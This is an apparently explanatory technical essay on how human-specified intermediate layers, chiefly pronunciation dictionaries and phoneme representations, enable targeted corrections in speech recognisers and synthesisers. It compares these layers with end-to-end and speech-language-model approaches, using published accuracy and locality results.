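# Human-specified intermediate representations and the targeted correction of learned systems

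## What a targeted correction is, and what an intermediate layer offers it

A human-specified intermediate representation is a layer between a computer system's input and output, with units and meanings that people chose. Speech recognisers long converted sound into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and then phonemes into words. Driving software sorted camera images into labelled objects before it planned a path, and many robots followed plans made of symbolic steps. Engineers used such layers to divide a hard problem into parts. The layers also gave them a place to make targeted corrections, or patches, which are changes meant to fix one specific fault and leave everything else as it was.

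Many newer systems learn to map input directly to output from examples, often without a human-specified intermediate layer. Losing that layer may have made targeted correction harder, or easy correction may still be possible by other means; the evidence differs between speech, medical imaging, driving, robotics and language models. This matters for safety as well as convenience, because a person who finds a dangerous fault in an AI system needs a way to remove it without adding others.

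### One misheard surname, two repairs

Suppose a user tells a voice assistant to call a colleague named Wojcik, who pronounces the name "VOY-chick", and the assistant searches the contacts for "voice check". Older recognisers contain a pronunciation dictionary, which lists each word with its phonemes. Adding one line to it, with the spelling Wojcik and the phonemes V, OY, CH, IH, K, corrects the error without any new recordings. *Learning Personalized Pronunciations for Contact Name Recognition* (Bruguier, Peng and Beaufays, 2016) describes a system that inferred pronunciations from users' corrections and made them available within minutes, so users didn't need to know the phonetic alphabet. Recognisers that learn spelling directly from pairs of text and audio have no such dictionary, and *Phoebe* (Bruguier, 2019) reports that they misspell rare words more often.

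For a recogniser without a dictionary, the obvious repair is to gather recordings of the name and train the system further. Sim, Beaufays and colleagues (2019), in *Personalization of End-to-end Speech Recognition On Mobile Devices For Named Entities*, tried this at Google on a recogniser with about 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They recruited 100 people, who each read out 50 training sentences (4.6 minutes of speech) containing five difficult names. Before the repair, the system recognised 2.4% of the names in a separate set of test sentences. Boosting the probability of the listed names during recognition, which needs only a list of names, raised this to 30.1%. Combining the boost with further training on the recordings, with every transcript fully corrected, raised it to 73.5%. Sim and colleagues estimated that the training would take between 2.5 and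 5.5 hours on a Pixel 3 phone.

Commercial services still offer both repairs. Microsoft Azure's *Training and testing datasets*, a guide for customers adapting a speech recogniser, recommends 1 KB to 1 MB of text for pronunciations (a kilobyte holds a few dozen names) and 1 to 100 hours of audio for training on recordings with human-labelled transcripts.

Adding a line to the dictionary is faster than training the model, and its effect is also more predictable. The engineer knows beforehand roughly which behaviour the new line will change, but nobody can say beforehand what else five hours of training will do to 117 million parameters. The dictionary is a handle, which is a point in a system where a person can change one thing and so change one behaviour in a predictable way.

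### Modular systems, end-to-end systems, and some notation

The older recogniser is a modular system, made of separately built parts that pass defined outputs to one another. An end-to-end system learns as a whole, from input to output. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, distinguishes the two by what the parts pass to each other. In a modular car, the perception part passes finished results, such as bounding boxes (rectangles around detected objects), to the planning part. In an end-to-end car, the parts exchange learned numerical features, and training adjusts all the parts together to drive well.

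Chen and colleagues stress that an end-to-end system can still produce bounding boxes and predicted trajectories as intermediate outputs, and that several of the best systems of the time kept a modular design and trained all the components jointly. How a system is trained therefore doesn't determine whether it has a named layer.

Write x for the input, c for the intermediate value and y for the output. One stage, g, computes c = g(x), and a later stage, f, computes y = f(c). For the surname, x is the sound, c the string of phonemes and y the text. (This is a simplification, since real recognisers weigh many candidate strings at once.)

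An override replaces c for one input only, while the system runs. If g has produced B, OY, CH, IH, K and a person changes the B to a V, the output becomes f(c\*), where c\* is the corrected string. Neither g nor f changes, so g may well make the same mistake the next time the user says the name. A standing patch changes g, f, or a table that one of them consults, and it applies to all later inputs of the same kind. The dictionary is such a table. If we call it T, then y = f(c, T), and the new line turns T into T′. A standing patch removes the need for repeated overrides, but a bad one can cause errors on every later input it applies to.

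Overriding c instead of y lets a person supply the part they know and leaves the rest of the calculation to f. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for doctors who use an image classifier. A doctor can see that a chest X-ray shows fluid in the lungs and can correct the system's entry for that finding. But the doctor may not know how far the finding should shift the final prediction, since the relationship may be nonlinear.

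All this assumes that f depends only on c, as in a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that computes its answer solely from named concepts. Many end-to-end systems with named outputs are closer to y = f(c, r), where r is leakage, information that passes through or around the named layer but isn't part of what the names mean. For example, a driving system might draw a box around a pedestrian on the engineers' screen while its planner relies almost entirely on r. Deleting the box would then change the display but hardly affect the steering.

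### Four conditions for a working handle

A readable layer is therefore not yet a handle. It becomes one when:

1. a person can see which value is wrong;
2. the person can write the right value;
3. the later stages act on the new value;
4. little else changes.

Named layers are most useful for seeing which value is wrong. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), a language model turns a user's question into a specification with named properties. The paper reports that models could often detect that a specification was likely wrong but struggled to say what was wrong with it. A person could find the faulty property by comparing the specification with the question, which is much harder when the same intent is scattered through ordinary program code.

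To write the right value, a person has to know the layer's vocabulary. Wojcik's friends all know how the name sounds, but few of them could write it in phonemes. The problem is worse when the layer has no entry for the thing that went wrong. If a list of object labels doesn't include "overturned lorry", an engineer has no correct label to write.

Whether later stages act on the new value is an empirical matter, and the answer can disappoint. Basu (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found that the internal state of a language model separated dangerous from harmless medical cases almost perfectly, yet four methods of intervening on such states corrected at best a minority of the errors. Laguna and colleagues propose a number for this condition, which they call intervenability. With L for the penalty on a wrong output and y\* for the right output, it is the average over many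 inputs of

L(f(c), y\*) − L(f(c\*), y\*),

that is, the penalty before the override minus the penalty after it. (Their formula also covers edited values other than the correct ones.) A value near zero means that corrections to c do not help on average, and a negative value means that they make the output worse.

It is hard to contain a change in a network without a named layer. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows why with a toy network that has one input, one output and three hidden units. Its graph consists of three straight pieces, over the inputs from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. Changing a single weight from 1 to 2 changed the slope of the last piece, as expected, but it also moved the start of that piece from 1 to 0.5, so inputs between 0.5 and 1 received new outputs as a side effect. This happened because each weight helps to set both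 the slopes and the points where the pieces meet. The image classifier in the paper's opening example is much larger, with 727,626 parameters.

Sotoudeh and Thakur get round this by giving the network two copies of its weights, one that sets where the pieces meet and one that sets the values within them, and changing only the second. Finding the smallest change to one layer that corrects the network's outputs on a given list of inputs then becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Correctness is guaranteed only for the listed inputs, and "smallest" refers to the change in the weights, so the effect on other inputs still has to be tested.

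A named layer also does not guarantee that a correction will change only its target. When language models repaired the specifications in the what-if study, they also edited properties next to the faulty one. The repairs removed five errors in objectives and constraints but introduced six new ones.

### Measuring a correction

Four measures let us compare patches as different as a dictionary line and a retrained network. Efficacy is how often a correction fixes the fault it was made for. Locality is how little it changes behaviour it was not meant to change. Generalisation is whether it also fixes the same fault in new wordings, scenes or contexts. The fourth measure is how many people and how much data and time the correction requires. Sotoudeh and Thakur use almost the same list, but their fourth measure is "efficiency", the speed of the repair algorithm. Researchers who make weight edits,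 small computed changes to a trained network's parameters meant to alter one association, also use a similar list. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the field's usual terms as reliability (for efficacy), locality and generalizability.

Definitions of locality differ, and the choice of definition can change a result. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* describes a test that requires the edited model to keep giving its earlier output on unrelated inputs. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) considers only the answers that were right before the edit, and defines locality as 1 minus the flip rate, the share of those answers that the edit makes wrong. It measures generality by the fix rate, the share of related answers, wrong before the edit, that the edit corrects. A patch that happens to correct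 an unrelated error lowers the locality score on the first, stricter test but not under the flip rate. The flip rate seems more sensible for someone who only wants a better system, but a regulator who has already approved the system's behaviour may consider any unplanned change a drawback.

The medical study also tests whether a clinician's correction on an image with a single finding holds in images that show the same finding among others. A second test uses a single image with several findings and checks whether a correction about one finding makes a correct answer about another wrong.

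The Google experiment looks less impressive when judged on all four measures. The 73.5% recall was measured on sentences outside the training set, so it reflects both efficacy and some generalisation. Locality suffered in a separate test with four of the speakers, where the word error rate on ordinary voice searches rose from 7.3% to 11.4% after fifteen passes through the training recordings. With a penalty on changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task, it rose only to 9.7%. The recogniser also began to write the new names where nobody had said them, and in the version with the best recall, about one in five of the names it produced was wrong. The method takes effort from the user as well as time on the phone, since the best recall required users to correct every error in the transcripts. When they corrected only the names, recall was 64.4%.

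Retraining from the beginning takes longer still. Sotoudeh and Thakur estimate days or weeks even for their small image classifier, and they point out that the original data may be private or lost. Retraining can also introduce new faults. Further training on a small set of failures takes much less time, but the network may forget part of what it had learned, a risk that Sim and colleagues measured.

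### Why engineers removed the layers

Engineers accepted these drawbacks because they expected systems without hand-made boundaries to perform better, and often they did. Chen and colleagues explain the reasoning for cars. In a modular car, engineers optimise each part for a different target, such as a detection score for the detector and safety and comfort for the planner. The detector with the best score may not be the best one for the planner. Errors also accumulate from part to part, and information gets lost. Joint training optimises every part for driving itself, and developers can hope to improve the result by adding data and computing power. Chen and colleagues grant that the modular design is easier to interpret and debug.

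In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a domain into their systems. They find this satisfying and it helps in the short term, but it later holds progress back. He argues that the breakthrough eventually comes from methods that put more computation into search and learning, because computation keeps getting cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

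Sutton's essay includes phonemes among its examples of built-in human knowledge. In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, while others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation. The statistical methods won. Deep learning later produced far better recognisers with even less human knowledge. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision. He says that using human knowledge and using more computation "need not run counter to each other", but that time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer take full advantage of computation.

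This account slightly understates the role of phonemes. Speech recognisers based on hidden Markov models kept using phonemes and a pronunciation dictionary for decades, so a statistical system can still have a named layer to patch. Sutton also judges methods by how well they perform, not by how hard it is to fix one fault in a finished system, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still see the loss of the dictionary as a drawback.

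In the ICLR blog post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) doubts that large language models support Sutton's argument. Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which Rogers says leaves a loophole for the human knowledge in the training data. A program that plays Go can generate any number of equally informative games, but language models depend on text that people wrote. Rogers argues that model-generated text doesn't remove this dependence, because it can supply more examples of a form, such as the summary, but not the facts that go into one. Developers now also select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the older practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now sample hundreds of examples for each pattern.

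Sutton concedes some of this. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more instance of the lesson. Patel asked why researchers could not start from a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but that in practice it has always turned out badly because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. Rogers expects systems to keep depending on human knowledge wherever it is a large part of what they have to model, as it is with language. So they disagree about whether experience can ever replace what people now supply in writing, and no one has yet built a system that would settle the question.

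The form of the knowledge matters as much as its origin to someone fixing a fault. In any language, a few patterns are very common and most are rare. Almost any large sample of text will cover the common ones without anyone listing them, but developers do not know which rare ones are missing. They find out one failure at a time, a practice Rogers calls "whack-a-specific-mole". Surnames are among the rare patterns, as Bruguier and colleagues observed of the names in people's contact lists. With a dictionary, an engineer can at least look up Wojcik and find that it is missing.

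## Speech recognition: the pronunciation dictionary and what replaced it

The dictionary line that fixed the recognition of Wojcik belongs to a hybrid recogniser, which has three separately built parts. The acoustic model estimates which phonemes the sound contains, the pronunciation dictionary (or lexicon) converts phonemes into words, and the language model estimates how probable each sequence of words is. End-to-end recognisers combine all three in one network, and their developers have since tried several ways to make them recognise names like Wojcik.

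### How the hybrid recogniser joins its parts

Engineers usually join the parts as weighted finite-state transducers, which Mohri, Pereira and Riley (2008) explain in *Speech Recognition with Weighted Finite-State Transducers*. A transducer is a network of states joined by arrows, each with an input symbol, an output symbol and a weight, such as a probability. The paper's toy dictionary contains the word "data". The first arrow takes in D and outputs the whole word, and the later arrows output nothing. Two alternative arrows follow, one for EY and one for AE, with probability 0.5 each. The next two are for T (0.3) and DX, the quick tap of American speech (0.7), and a last arrow takes in the final vowel, AX. The pronunciation D, EY, DX, AX therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

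A full recogniser uses at least three transducers. G is the language model, and L is the dictionary. C is needed because the acoustic model distinguishes phonemes by their neighbours, so that the vowel of "cat" is a unit of its own, "AE between K and T". C translates such units into plain phonemes. (The documentation of Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit, adds a fourth transducer, H, for the stages within each unit.)

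Composition, written ∘, links C, L and G by matching the outputs of each to the inputs of the next. L∘G has one path for each pairing of a path in L that outputs a string of words with a path in G that accepts that string. The whole network is C∘L∘G.

Weights multiply along a path. Programs usually store negative logarithms instead, so that the weights add up and work like costs. For a sound x, a phoneme string c and a text y, the total is

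cost = A(x, c) + L(c, y) + G(y),

where A comes from the acoustic model and C adds nothing. The recogniser searches for the cheapest path and outputs its text.

### Adding Ronkonkoma

Ronkonkoma is a hamlet on Long Island, pronounced "ron-KONG-kuh-muh". A hybrid recogniser without the word in its dictionary will never output it, because no path contains it. To add the word, an engineer changes both L and G. L gains a chain of ten arrows, for R, AA, N, K, AA, NG, K, AH, M and AH, the first of which outputs the word. G gains the word with a probability, perhaps as a member of a class of place names. An entry in L alone would have no effect, because composition keeps only words that both transducers contain. The acoustic model and C need no change if the acoustic model has learned these sounds from other words.

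The software then rebuilds the network. Mohri and colleagues merge paths that begin with the same phonemes, so in the merged dictionary Ronkonkoma shares its first three arrows with "Ron". On a business-news task, merging paths and shrinking the network made it about 18 times faster. But a network compiled in advance suits a fixed vocabulary, and phone users often add contacts. Hybrid voice assistants therefore typically keep the names of a user's contacts in a small separate transducer and join it to the main network during recognition.

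The patch's side effects are easy to bound. Suppose that for some recording the lowest-weight old path contains "on Concord" and has a weight of 120, both before and after the patch. If the lowest-weight new path has a weight of 112, the output changes, and if it has a weight of 131, the output stays the same. Every new path contains Ronkonkoma, so every changed transcript does too. There are small exceptions, because the new word takes a little probability from the others in G, and because real recognisers drop unpromising paths early to save time. An engineer can still check the patch by searching for that one word, which was not possible with the further training at Google.

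Any harm from adding a line to the dictionary thus falls on speech that sounds like the new word. *Generation and Pruning of Pronunciation Variants to Improve ASR Accuracy* (2016) presents a method that learns new pronunciations from recordings and chooses those that maximise combined accuracy on the target word and similar-sounding words. It also limits the number of pronunciations per word. On a database of more than 13,000 names, the method reduced errors by 42% without affecting the recognition of similar words. The baseline dictionary already had the standard pronunciation of over 97% of the words in those names, so much of the error came from people who pronounced them differently.

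Bruguier and colleagues had the same difficulty with contact names, which have no commonly accepted spelling or pronunciation. The pronunciations their system learned from users' corrections reduced word error on difficult names by a relative 15%, and users did nothing beyond correcting a mistake. A related Google patent, Beaufays, Bruguier and Peng (2018), *Learning personalized entity pronunciations*, describes a pronunciation dictionary that stores such pronunciations, so each one stays in effect as a patch.

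### The case for removing the dictionary

Experts have to write and maintain a pronunciation dictionary, and they make mistakes. Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2017) at Google tested in *No Need for a Lexicon?* whether an end-to-end recogniser still benefits from one. Their network has an encoder, which turns sound into features, an attention mechanism, which selects the features relevant to the next symbol, and a decoder, which outputs that symbol given the earlier ones. They trained one version to output letters, digits and punctuation, and another to output 44 phonemes and an end-of-word marker. The first version produced written words directly, whereas the phoneme version still needed the dictionary (L) and a language model (G) to turn its output into words.

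Both versions learned from about 12,500 hours of American voice searches. With a simpler attention mechanism, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) was 9.8% for letters and 9.7% for phonemes. With a stronger one, it was 8.0% for letters and 8.6% for phonemes. Sainath and colleagues suggest that joint learning helps more as the network improves, which fits Sutton's argument about built-in knowledge.

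The gap was wider when one system had to recognize several dialects. The letter-based system had 18.4% word error on Indian English, against 31.6% for the phoneme-based system, and its error rate was 4.0 to 4.9 points lower for Britain, South Africa, Kenya, and Nigeria and Ghana. Some of the phoneme-based system's errors came from the dictionary, such as transcribing "Chris Moyles" as "Chris Miles". But that system used a single dictionary for all the dialects, which was bound to suit some speakers badly. Separate dictionaries, which someone would have had to write, might have narrowed the gap.

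The phoneme version did better, however, on proper nouns and rare words. It correctly produced "Head Start Ronkonkoma New York", where the letter version produced "Head Start on Concord New York". Only the phoneme version spelled Charles Lindbergh's name correctly. Sainath and colleagues credit the dictionary together with the language model, which was trained on a billion words of text, so these examples can't show how much the dictionary contributed alone. The experiment compared the average accuracy of two finished systems and didn't test corrections. An average over all words can also hide a high error rate on names.

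### What Apple measured

Apple's engineers later measured both contributions. In *Personalization of CTC-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition Using Pronunciation-Driven Subword Tokenization*, Lei, Pusateri and colleagues (2023) compared a hybrid recogniser with an end-to-end one on requests to a voice assistant. The English test set had 49,400 requests, of which 18,400 contained a contact's name.

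Their first remedy was contextual biasing, which means giving the recogniser a list of likely words at run time. The oldest form is shallow fusion. While the recogniser compares candidate transcripts, it adds a score from an outside language model to the score from the network, and picks the text y with the lowest

−log p(y | x) − λ log q(y).

Here p is the network's probability, q is the outside model's, and λ is the weight given to the outside model. For biasing, engineers build q from the user's list. Suppose the network gives "call voice check" a penalty of 4 and "call Wojcik" a penalty of 9. A bonus of 6 for listed names makes Wojcik win, but a bonus of 4 doesn't. A very large bonus would also turn a genuine "voice check" into Wojcik. Apple's version has a placeholder for contacts in the general language model, and wherever a contact might occur, the recogniser consults a small transducer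 built from the user's address book.

Biasing fails when the network gives the correct spelling so little probability that no reasonable bonus can make up for it. Apple's network outputs fragments of spelling called wordpieces, and when the audio is "VOY-chick" it may give almost no probability to the fragments of "Wojcik". Lei and colleagues therefore brought pronunciations back. They look up the name's phonemes in a dictionary, or estimate them from the spelling if the name isn't listed. A small model then predicts which fragments the network is likely to produce for those phonemes, perhaps "voy" and "chick". The contact transducer accepts these fragments as another way to reach the entry Wojcik, so the user sees the right spelling.

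The last step, prior normalisation, subtracts an estimate of how common each fragment is in general, which raises the scores of rare fragments relative to common ones. The table shows the share of contact names that each system got wrong, and the last column shows the word error rate over all English requests.

| System | English names | Mandarin names | German names | English, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
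| Hybrid | 3.48% | 3.51% | 4.20% | 3.88% |
| End-to-end, no contact list | 36.3% | 49.23% | 40.38% | 6.95% |
| With contextual biasing | 7.18% | 4.81% | 6.76% | 4.13% |
| With one respelling per pronunciation | 4.93% | 4.01% | 5.3% | 3.92% |
| With four respellings per pronunciation | 4.25% | 3.59% | 4.76% | 3.86% |
| With prior normalisation as well | 3.67% | 3.44% | 4.04% | 3.73% |

The rise in errors from 3.48% to 36.3% overstates the dictionary's contribution, because the hybrid system presumably had the user's contacts and the plain end-to-end system did not. Most of the extra errors came from not knowing which names were likely, and a list of spellings fixed that. With the list, the end-to-end system's error rate was 7.18%, about twice the hybrid system's 3.48%, which is a fairer measure of the dictionary's contribution. Adding pronunciations closed roughly four-fifths of this gap,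 and normalisation closed most of the rest. Pronunciations helped English most, which Lei and colleagues attribute to spelling being a better guide to sound in German and Mandarin.

The final system was slightly more accurate than the hybrid over all English words and on requests without a contact's name (an error rate of 4.28% against 4.44%). So Apple got the accuracy of end-to-end learning and could still fix a name, but its engineers had to rebuild that ability outside the network, and it is less direct than before. In the hybrid system, a dictionary line creates the path that the sound has to match. In the new one, the line helps only if the small model correctly predicts how the network will misspell the name, and a retrained network may misspell it differently.

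### Lists that the network learns to use

Shallow fusion leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its scores with a separate calculation. Attention-based biasing instead trains the network to use a list. *How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) compares two versions of this method, both added to OpenAI's recogniser Whisper.

In the first method, which I will call matching, an encoder summarises each list entry as a single vector of numbers. An extra vector stands for "nothing relevant". At each transcription step, the network compares its current state with all these vectors and selects the best match. If the match is a list entry, attention over its spelling influences the next symbol, and the other entries have no effect.

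The other version extends the network's vocabulary. Each list entry becomes a single new symbol, so the network can output "Ronkonkoma" in one step instead of spelling it out. In both versions, training adjusts only the added parts and uses lists of 200 entries, most of them distractors (words that nobody says in the recording). After that, a user can change the list without further training.

Several groups have given such systems pronunciations as well as spellings. *Phoebe*, by Bruguier, reported 16% fewer word errors with both than with spellings alone. *PROCTER*, by Pandey, Ren and colleagues, added phoneme information to the recogniser of Amazon's Alexa, also to improve accuracy.

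Speech language models, large language models that accept sound as well as text, need no special module because a user can write the list into the prompt. Huber and Waibel tested three of them against the two Whisper versions on audiobooks, company earnings calls and YouTube videos. The table shows the error rate on the listed words when the list contained only the rare words in the recording, and when 250 distractors were added. Without any list, plain Whisper got 23.33% of these words wrong in the easier audiobooks and 48.07% on YouTube.

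| System | Audiobooks, no distractors | Audiobooks, 250 distractors | YouTube, no distractors | YouTube, 250 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with matching | 7.12% | 7.23% | 16.90% | 17.23% |
| Whisper with extended vocabulary | 4.60% | 4.71% | 5.73% | 6.69% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 6.24% | 10.95% | 24.52% | 48.32% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.10% | 3.83% | 5.08% | 26.98% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.96% | 9.86% | 4.17% | 27.92% |

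With a short list and no distractors, the best speech language models did better than the Whisper versions. Adding distractors raised their error on listed words by 39% to 570%, depending on the model and the recordings, and Whisper with the extended vocabulary then did much better on YouTube recordings. On audiobooks, Qwen3-Omni still led with 250 distractors, but it has 30 billion parameters, compared with Whisper's 1.5 billion. The extended vocabulary, which other researchers devised, did best among the Whisper versions, ahead of matching, a design from Huber's own earlier work.

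The speech language models also did better with words near the beginning of the prompt, so Huber and Waibel sorted every list alphabetically to keep the comparison fair. Adding names above an existing one in a prompt can therefore weaken its correction. The order of entries in a pronunciation dictionary has no effect on the output, and neither does the order of the list in the two Whisper versions.

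The Whisper versions also had locality problems. With 250 distractors, the extended vocabulary raised the error on unlisted words in the easier audiobooks from 2.55% to 3.03%, mostly because the network inserted list entries that nobody had said. The increase was larger for rare words missing from the list. On earnings calls, 250 distractors raised the error on such words from 18.73% to 28.98% with the extended vocabulary, and to 21.99% with matching.

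### Shorter lists and adjustable weights

Long lists can be shortened before transcription. Huber and Waibel had Qwen3-Omni judge whether each listed word occurred in the recording. This kept between 93.8% and 98.8% of the words that occurred and cut the average list to between 1.0 and 3.7 words. With 250 distractors, VibeVoice-ASR's error on YouTube then fell from 27.92% to 8.71%, still above the 6.69% error with the extended vocabulary. The method needs an extra pass through a large model to check each word against each recording, which takes a lot of computation when the list is an address book. *VISH-ASR* (2026) tests selecting likely words from lists of 2,000.

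More training also helps. *RLBR* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal used short lists well but got worse as they grew, because it had seen too few examples with long lists. Fine-tuning on such examples improved it, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for getting listed words right then cut the remaining errors on those words by 28% to 44%. Developers need to do this training only once, and users can then supply their own lists.

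A prompt also provides no way to set how strongly the list should count. *LOGIC* (Wang, Xue and Li, 2026, Microsoft) restores that control by applying the idea of shallow fusion to a speech language model. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of any possible next symbol that would continue a listed name. If the match then breaks off, a penalty proportional to the number of matched symbols offsets the bonus, so that a different name with the same beginning gains less of an advantage.

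With the bonus at 0.4, errors on people's names fell by an average of 9% across 11 language varieties, and false alarms (listed names that appear where nobody said them) rose by 0.3 percentage points. The system now wrote "Mira" instead of "mirror" and "Yvonne" instead of "If I". With the bonus at 1.0, the average reduction was 17%. Wang and colleagues recommend the higher setting for voice commands and the lower one for dictation, but they give no false-alarm rate for the higher setting. Adding the bonus to a prompt that already contained the names reduced errors by a further 5%.

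Prompts have an advantage over dictionaries because they can describe a situation as well as list words. Huber and Waibel give the example of a speech language model that can choose "Far East" over the similar-sounding "forest" because the prompt mentions the Pacific Rim. Their experiment tested only word lists, so it didn't measure this ability.

### Corrections in ordinary spelling

A list of spellings is least useful for a name like Wojcik, whose spelling is a poor guide to its sound. Supplying the pronunciation solves this, but few users can write one. In an earlier paper, *Context Biasing for Pronunciations-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Huber and Waibel (2025) use the recogniser's mistake instead of a pronunciation.

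Huber and Waibel give the example of Antonio Llarden, a speaker on an earnings call. The recogniser wrote "Yarden" in one sentence and "Yardenko" in another, even with "Llarden" on the list. A search-and-replace from "Yardenko" to "Llarden" would have missed the first sentence. Huber and Waibel instead add the user's correction to the list as a pair, Yarden → Llarden. The matching step uses the vector for "Yarden", which resembles what the network extracts from the audio, and the spelling step uses "Llarden". The wrong word thus serves as a pronunciation guide in ordinary letters.

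The two spellings in the pair can fall out of alignment after the first letters, because the network is now outputting "Llarden" while the matching step looks for "Yarden". The program therefore adds a bonus to each successive symbol of the correct spelling until the word is complete. The bonus worked best at 25, which is more than the average gap between the top symbol's score and the mean score (19.5), so it nearly determined the spelling.

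On 637 excerpts from earnings calls, the error on listed words was 18.73% without a list and 11.74% with an ordinary one. Search-and-replace lowered it to 10.71%, and the paired entries lowered it to 9.56%, a further relative reduction of 11%. The corrections were made for one sentence and tested on others, so this figure also measures generalisation. The pairs did worse on locality, with an error on all other words of 12.95%, compared with 12.39% for search-and-replace. Those words are far more numerous, so search-and-replace had the lower error overall.

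The method can't repair a word that the recogniser left out, because there is no wrong word to pair with the right one. It can also cause false alarms when the wrong word is common. For example, a correction from "voice check" to "Wojcik" could misfire when a speaker actually says "voice check". For such cases, Huber and Waibel suggest keeping the entry only for the session where it is relevant.

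In *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues*, Novitasari, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) at IBM have users describe how a name sounds using familiar words. The prompt pairs each listed name with common words whose first syllables, spoken in order, resemble it. "Shelley" gets "sheriff, legal", and "Wojcik" might get "voyage, chicken". On the harder audiobook recordings, their speech language model got 20.5% of the listed words wrong when the prompt left out the list, and 5.8% when it included a 200-word list with spellings alone. Syllable hints reduced this to 5.1%, and accurate phonemes to 3.4%. The error rate on other words hardly changed.

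The best hints in that test, at 4.4%, were single common words chosen mainly because their spelling was closest to the name's. That average may not hold for the hardest names, since a word that looks like Wojcik may not sound like it. Phonemes remain the most accurate way to write a correction for someone who knows them or has software that supplies them. *PAC* (2025) puts them in the prompt after each spelling, as in "PAC (P AE1 K)". People also have to describe a name's sound when they want a synthetic voice to pronounce it correctly.

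### Phonemes inside speech language models

Some researchers have now put a phoneme layer back into the recogniser itself, for the sake of accuracy. Many speech language models consist of an encoder for the sound and a language model for the text, joined by a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's features into a form the language model can use. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Phonemes vs. Projectors*, replaced the projector with written phonemes. The encoder proposes several phoneme strings, and the language model turns them into words. The probability of a text is

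p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | c),

summed over the phoneme strings c, of which the system keeps the best eight. The language model receives nothing but the phonemes, so there is no leakage around the layer.

For Tatar, with 20 hours of training speech, word error was 17.44% with phonemes and 33.58% with a projector. Both systems used the same encoder, but it had learned from phoneme labels in ten languages including Tatar, which may have favoured the phoneme version. With 960 hours of English, the two systems had almost the same word error when the encoder had the same phoneme training, at 2.78% for phonemes and 2.85% for the projector on the easier recordings. Phonemes therefore seem to help English mainly as a training signal, and a developer can get that benefit without keeping the phoneme layer.

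*Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) also reports better accuracy from a language model that writes the phonemes before the words. The model can still use the sound features when it writes the words, so leakage is possible, and correcting the phonemes might not correct the words. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that phonemes are easier to predict than characters in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, which have many more characters than phonemes.

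None of this automatically restores the old repair. In Li and colleagues' system, a person could in principle override the phoneme string for one recording, though they did not test this. A lasting fix is harder, because the language model has learned to turn phonemes into spelling and doesn't use a lookup table. The pronunciation dictionary now only supplies phoneme labels for the training recordings, so adding Ronkonkoma to it changes nothing until someone retrains the system.

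## Speech synthesis: correcting a mispronounced word without phoneme input

A speech synthesiser, like a recogniser, needs information about how words are pronounced. If a navigation app reads the name Wojcik as "WODGE-sick", someone has to supply the correct pronunciation, "VOY-chick". For decades this took one line in a pronunciation dictionary, as it did in recognition. The correction was even more reliable in synthesis, because a synthesiser receives the word's exact spelling, while a recogniser has to identify the word from a recording.

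### The front end and its dictionary

A conventional synthesiser has a front end, which converts text into phonemes, and a back end, which converts phonemes into sound. The front end first writes out numbers and abbreviations, so that "Dr." becomes "Doctor" or "Drive". It then looks up each word in a pronunciation dictionary. If a word isn't listed, it estimates the phonemes from the spelling, using hand-written rules or a small trained model. This step is called grapheme-to-phoneme conversion, or G2P (graphemes are the units of writing). Some spellings, such as "lead", have more than one pronunciation, so the front end has to use the context to choose between them.

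In the notation used for recognisers, x is now the text, c the phonemes and y the sound. A person can override c for one occurrence of a word by putting it in a phoneme tag from SSML, a standard notation for including instructions to a synthesiser in the text. A dictionary entry changes the pronunciation wherever that spelling appears, so an entry with the Polish pronunciation of a name would also apply to an American family that says "WO-jick".

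Many newer synthesisers use a language model that takes in text and produces audio tokens, which are numerical codes for short stretches of sound. *SpeechSplice* (Kurihara, Ukita et al., 2026) credits this design with more natural speech, wider language coverage and the ability to copy a voice from a short sample. The design also removes the pronunciation dictionary, which *SonoEdit* (Singh, Singh et al., 2026) notes doesn't extend to inflected forms of a word. But the model learns pronunciation from its training recordings, where most surnames are rare or absent. A few of these systems accept phonemes as input, but most, according to *SpeechSplice*, no longer have an editable layer.

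### Phoneme tags in commercial systems

ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, has published manuals that show how support for phonemes has varied between its models. *Using pronunciation dictionaries* seems to describe the earliest state of this support, when phoneme tags worked only in English and with only two models, Flash v2 and Monolingual v1. Other models would "silently skip the word". In June 2026 ElevenLabs announced that it would remove Monolingual v1 on 9 July, so the undated guide must describe the situation before then.

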